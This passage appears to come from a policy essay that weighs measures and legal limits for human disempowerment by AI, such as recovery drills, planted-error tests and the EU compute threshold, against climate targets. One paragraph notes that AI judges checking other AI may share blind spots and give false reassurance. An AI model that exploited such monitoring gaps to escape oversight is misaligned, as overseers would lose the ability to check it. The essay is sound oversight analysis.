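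The remaining candidate is the time an institution would need to resume its essential work after losing its AI systems. A pensions office might need two weeks to start paying people by older methods, or two years if it first had to train staff and work out the rules from a system that nobody understood.

This measure comes closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear most, an irreversible loss of influence. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic way ever to restore it. An institution that can still work without AI has kept one way to restore influence. Its managers can also shorten the time by keeping experienced staff and written procedures.

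A threshold for disempowerment can sometimes be set at a natural level, because people can go only so long without a service. A hospital needs to treat emergencies within minutes, whereas a planning office could close for a month. The threshold could require each institution to restore its service before serious harm began. Someone would still have to decide what counts as serious, but people already know how to discuss missed pensions and untreated patients.

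Few institutions would know their recovery time without running a drill, which is expensive. An estimate on paper would probably be too optimistic. If ten offices each planned to hire the same retired experts, each could pass its own test, but they could not all recover at once.

A long recovery time also doesn't always mean that people have lost influence. A modern hospital can't run for long without electricity, but people still decide how it is run. The measure makes most sense where AI makes or prepares decisions. Even there, an institution could recover quickly and still ignore the public, as many did before AI existed.

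These are rough judgements of how the candidates compare with temperature:

| | Labour's share of income | Revenue from taxing work | Planted errors caught | Time to run without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to human influence | Partly | Partly | In one workplace | Closely, for reversibility |
| Well observed | Yes | Yes | Only with a standard test | Only with real drills |
| Attributable to AI | Poorly | Poorly | Partly | Well |
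| Controllable | Slowly | Easily, but also easy to distort | Yes | Yes |
| Easy to explain | Yes | Fairly | Yes | Yes |
| Natural level to defend | No | No | No | Sometimes |

The two national statistics are easy to observe but hard to interpret. The other two measure something more specific, but only within particular institutions, and nobody could sensibly average them into a single number for humanity. Temperature is unusual because it is a good measure on nearly every row.

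### How a limit could mislead

People would try to meet the limit without preserving human influence. If the law set a minimum for labour's share of income, an owner could take profits as salary. If it set a minimum for the share of planted errors that staff must catch, managers could warn them that a test was coming. Regulators can respond by varying the tests and comparing several measures, as tax inspectors do. Climate targets have the same problem, since governments can choose generous ways of counting the carbon their forests absorb. But false emissions reports don't change the temperature, so scientists can eventually detect the error. There is no similar independent measurement of human influence to check reports against.

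A limit can also make everything below it look safe. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, recalls that many people treated 1.5°C as a cliff edge, which the science had never described. After the first year above it, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. The essay sees a similar fixation on when artificial general intelligence will arrive. But it also credits the climate numbers with focusing attention and giving advocates something to hold governments to. Without any limit, each small transfer of decisions to AI can look harmless, and nobody has an agreed reason to object to the next one. This is a strong argument for a limit if officials describe it as a line of defence from the start, though the climate case shows that it is hard to keep such a description attached to a number.

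Averages could also mislead, because power is always shared unequally. In a single score like that of Sienicki and Sienicki, a rise in the influence of a few company founders could hide a loss for everyone else. Average global temperature also hides unequal harm, so the IPCC gave the distribution of harm its own bar on the burning embers diagram. For disempowerment, statisticians could publish separate figures for each group, or governments could apply the limit to the group with the least influence. Either approach would require agreement on which groups to count.

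Unlike CO2 molecules, companies can react to the limits that governments set. Suppose a government promises to restrict automation once labour's share of income falls to 50 per cent. When the share reaches 52 per cent, companies may hurry to automate before the rule takes effect, and so push it below the limit. The relationships used to set a limit can also change for other reasons. A researcher in 1970 who studied a century of oil production would have found little evidence that oil had harmed democracy, but the pattern changed soon afterwards, when governments took over the oil companies. Some reactions to a limit are useful, since it can serve as a focal point only if people respond to it. These problems are reasons to revise the limit regularly and to distrust estimates based on the distant past, but not to give up measuring.

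Finally, the people measuring disempowerment may depend on AI. Sharma and colleagues used one version of Claude to judge the conversations of other versions, and Anthropic relied on its own models to estimate how much of its research Claude led. An overseer with 36 staff will be tempted to do the same. If the AI doing the judging misses the same things as the AI being judged, the result will be falsely reassuring. People can guard against this by checking a random sample by hand and planting cases with known answers. This works only while enough people can still judge the answers, so a body that measures disempowerment should be able to work without AI.

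### The computing limit in European law

The EU has already put one numerical threshold for AI into law. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, reproduced by DATUREX, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Such a model falls under stricter rules for systemic risk. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the stricter rules to models below the threshold.

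A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand of them, running at full speed, would need less than 12 days. A developer can work this out before training starts, but nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists. Computing is also easy to control and explain, so the limit does well on most of the criteria that favoured temperature.

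The compute threshold does badly on the most important criterion, the link to harm. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model as capable as one that took 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the threshold. As chips get cheaper, ordinary models also cross it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. The EU's evaluation unit would have 36 people to cover them.

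The drafters expected this, and the same article requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Experts and EU governments have asked for a change, but as of April the Commission had not committed to one. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service updated in October 2026, notes that legislators amended the Act that year and that it will not take full effect until 2028.

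Critics can fairly call the number arbitrary, though that alone isn't a serious fault, since 2°C was partly arbitrary too. The larger problem is that, unlike a temperature limit, a computing limit needs constant updating, because the same amount of computing produces more ability every year.

The EU's threshold for training compute would be a poor limit for disempowerment because it doesn't show how many institutions use a model, what they let it decide or whether anyone can overrule it. A small model that decided every welfare claim in a country could take more influence away from people than a much larger one that only helped chemists. The threshold is useful for deciding which developers to inspect first, but regulators shouldn't use it for anything else.

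### Other ways to draw a line

One alternative is to track several indicators without combining them, as Victor and Kennel wanted to do with the planet's vital signs. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website, already gathers measures of AI's role in the economy, culture and other areas. Several indicators are harder to manipulate than one, and they can show that people are losing influence at work but keeping it in politics. But they don't determine when to act. If labour's share of income is falling while overseers are catching more errors, a minister who prefers to wait can cite the second figure. Agreeing in advance which combination requires action would bring back the problem of choosing a limit.

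Experts could also judge bands of risk, as they do for the burning embers. They might draw separate bars for the economy, the state and culture, record their reasons, and revise their answers after seeing what others thought. This would at least show how far they disagree. The bands would be less reliable than in climate science, because the embers all use global temperature as their scale and AI has no equivalent. Climate experts could also correct their estimates when coral reefs died sooner than expected, whereas experts on disempowerment have hardly any cases to learn from. Bands would be a reasonable way to organise research now, but a weak basis for law.

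Limits based on reversibility are more promising. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise and institutional knowledge needed to do so. A government could turn this into a rule, for example by letting a public body hand a type of decision to AI only if a yearly drill shows that people could take it back within a fixed time.

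The main objection is cost. A company that keeps staff it rarely needs will lose business to one that doesn't, the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. The rule would therefore have to bind all competitors, and it would be easier to begin with public bodies, which have no competitors. Some work also could not be taken back in full. Anthropic's engineers could not write by hand as much code as they now produce with Claude, so taking that work back would mean producing less. A drill also tests people's skills, but not whether those in charge are willing to give up control. A ruler who used AI to govern without officials or soldiers might be able to return power to people but refuse to do so.

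Governments could instead agree on a simple threshold and openly treat it as a convention. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in fields such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The convention might be that a named person must approve certain decisions and be free to refuse. Governments would not have to prove that danger begins exactly there, just as the strangers in Jaeger and Jaeger's example did not have to prove that the Eiffel Tower was the best place to meet in Paris. But it helps if everyone wants to agree. A country that expects to gain from moving faster than its rivals may not, and American opposition to international rules suggests that agreement is some way off. *Notes from the other existential risk* identifies one advantage over climate change, which is that only a handful of leading AI companies and a dozen or two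 states matter for now.

A rule that a person must approve decisions could also decay into signing whatever the system produces, as reportedly happened at Starbucks Korea. Planted errors would help detect this, and recovery drills would show whether the person could do anything other than sign. The three measures work better together than alone. A welfare office could adopt them now, setting the required catch rate to suit its cases and the recovery time according to how long claimants can wait for their money. If the office missed either target, the remedy would be fairly clear: hire or train more people, or give the AI less to decide. A single national or global score could fall without anyone being able to tell from it what to change.
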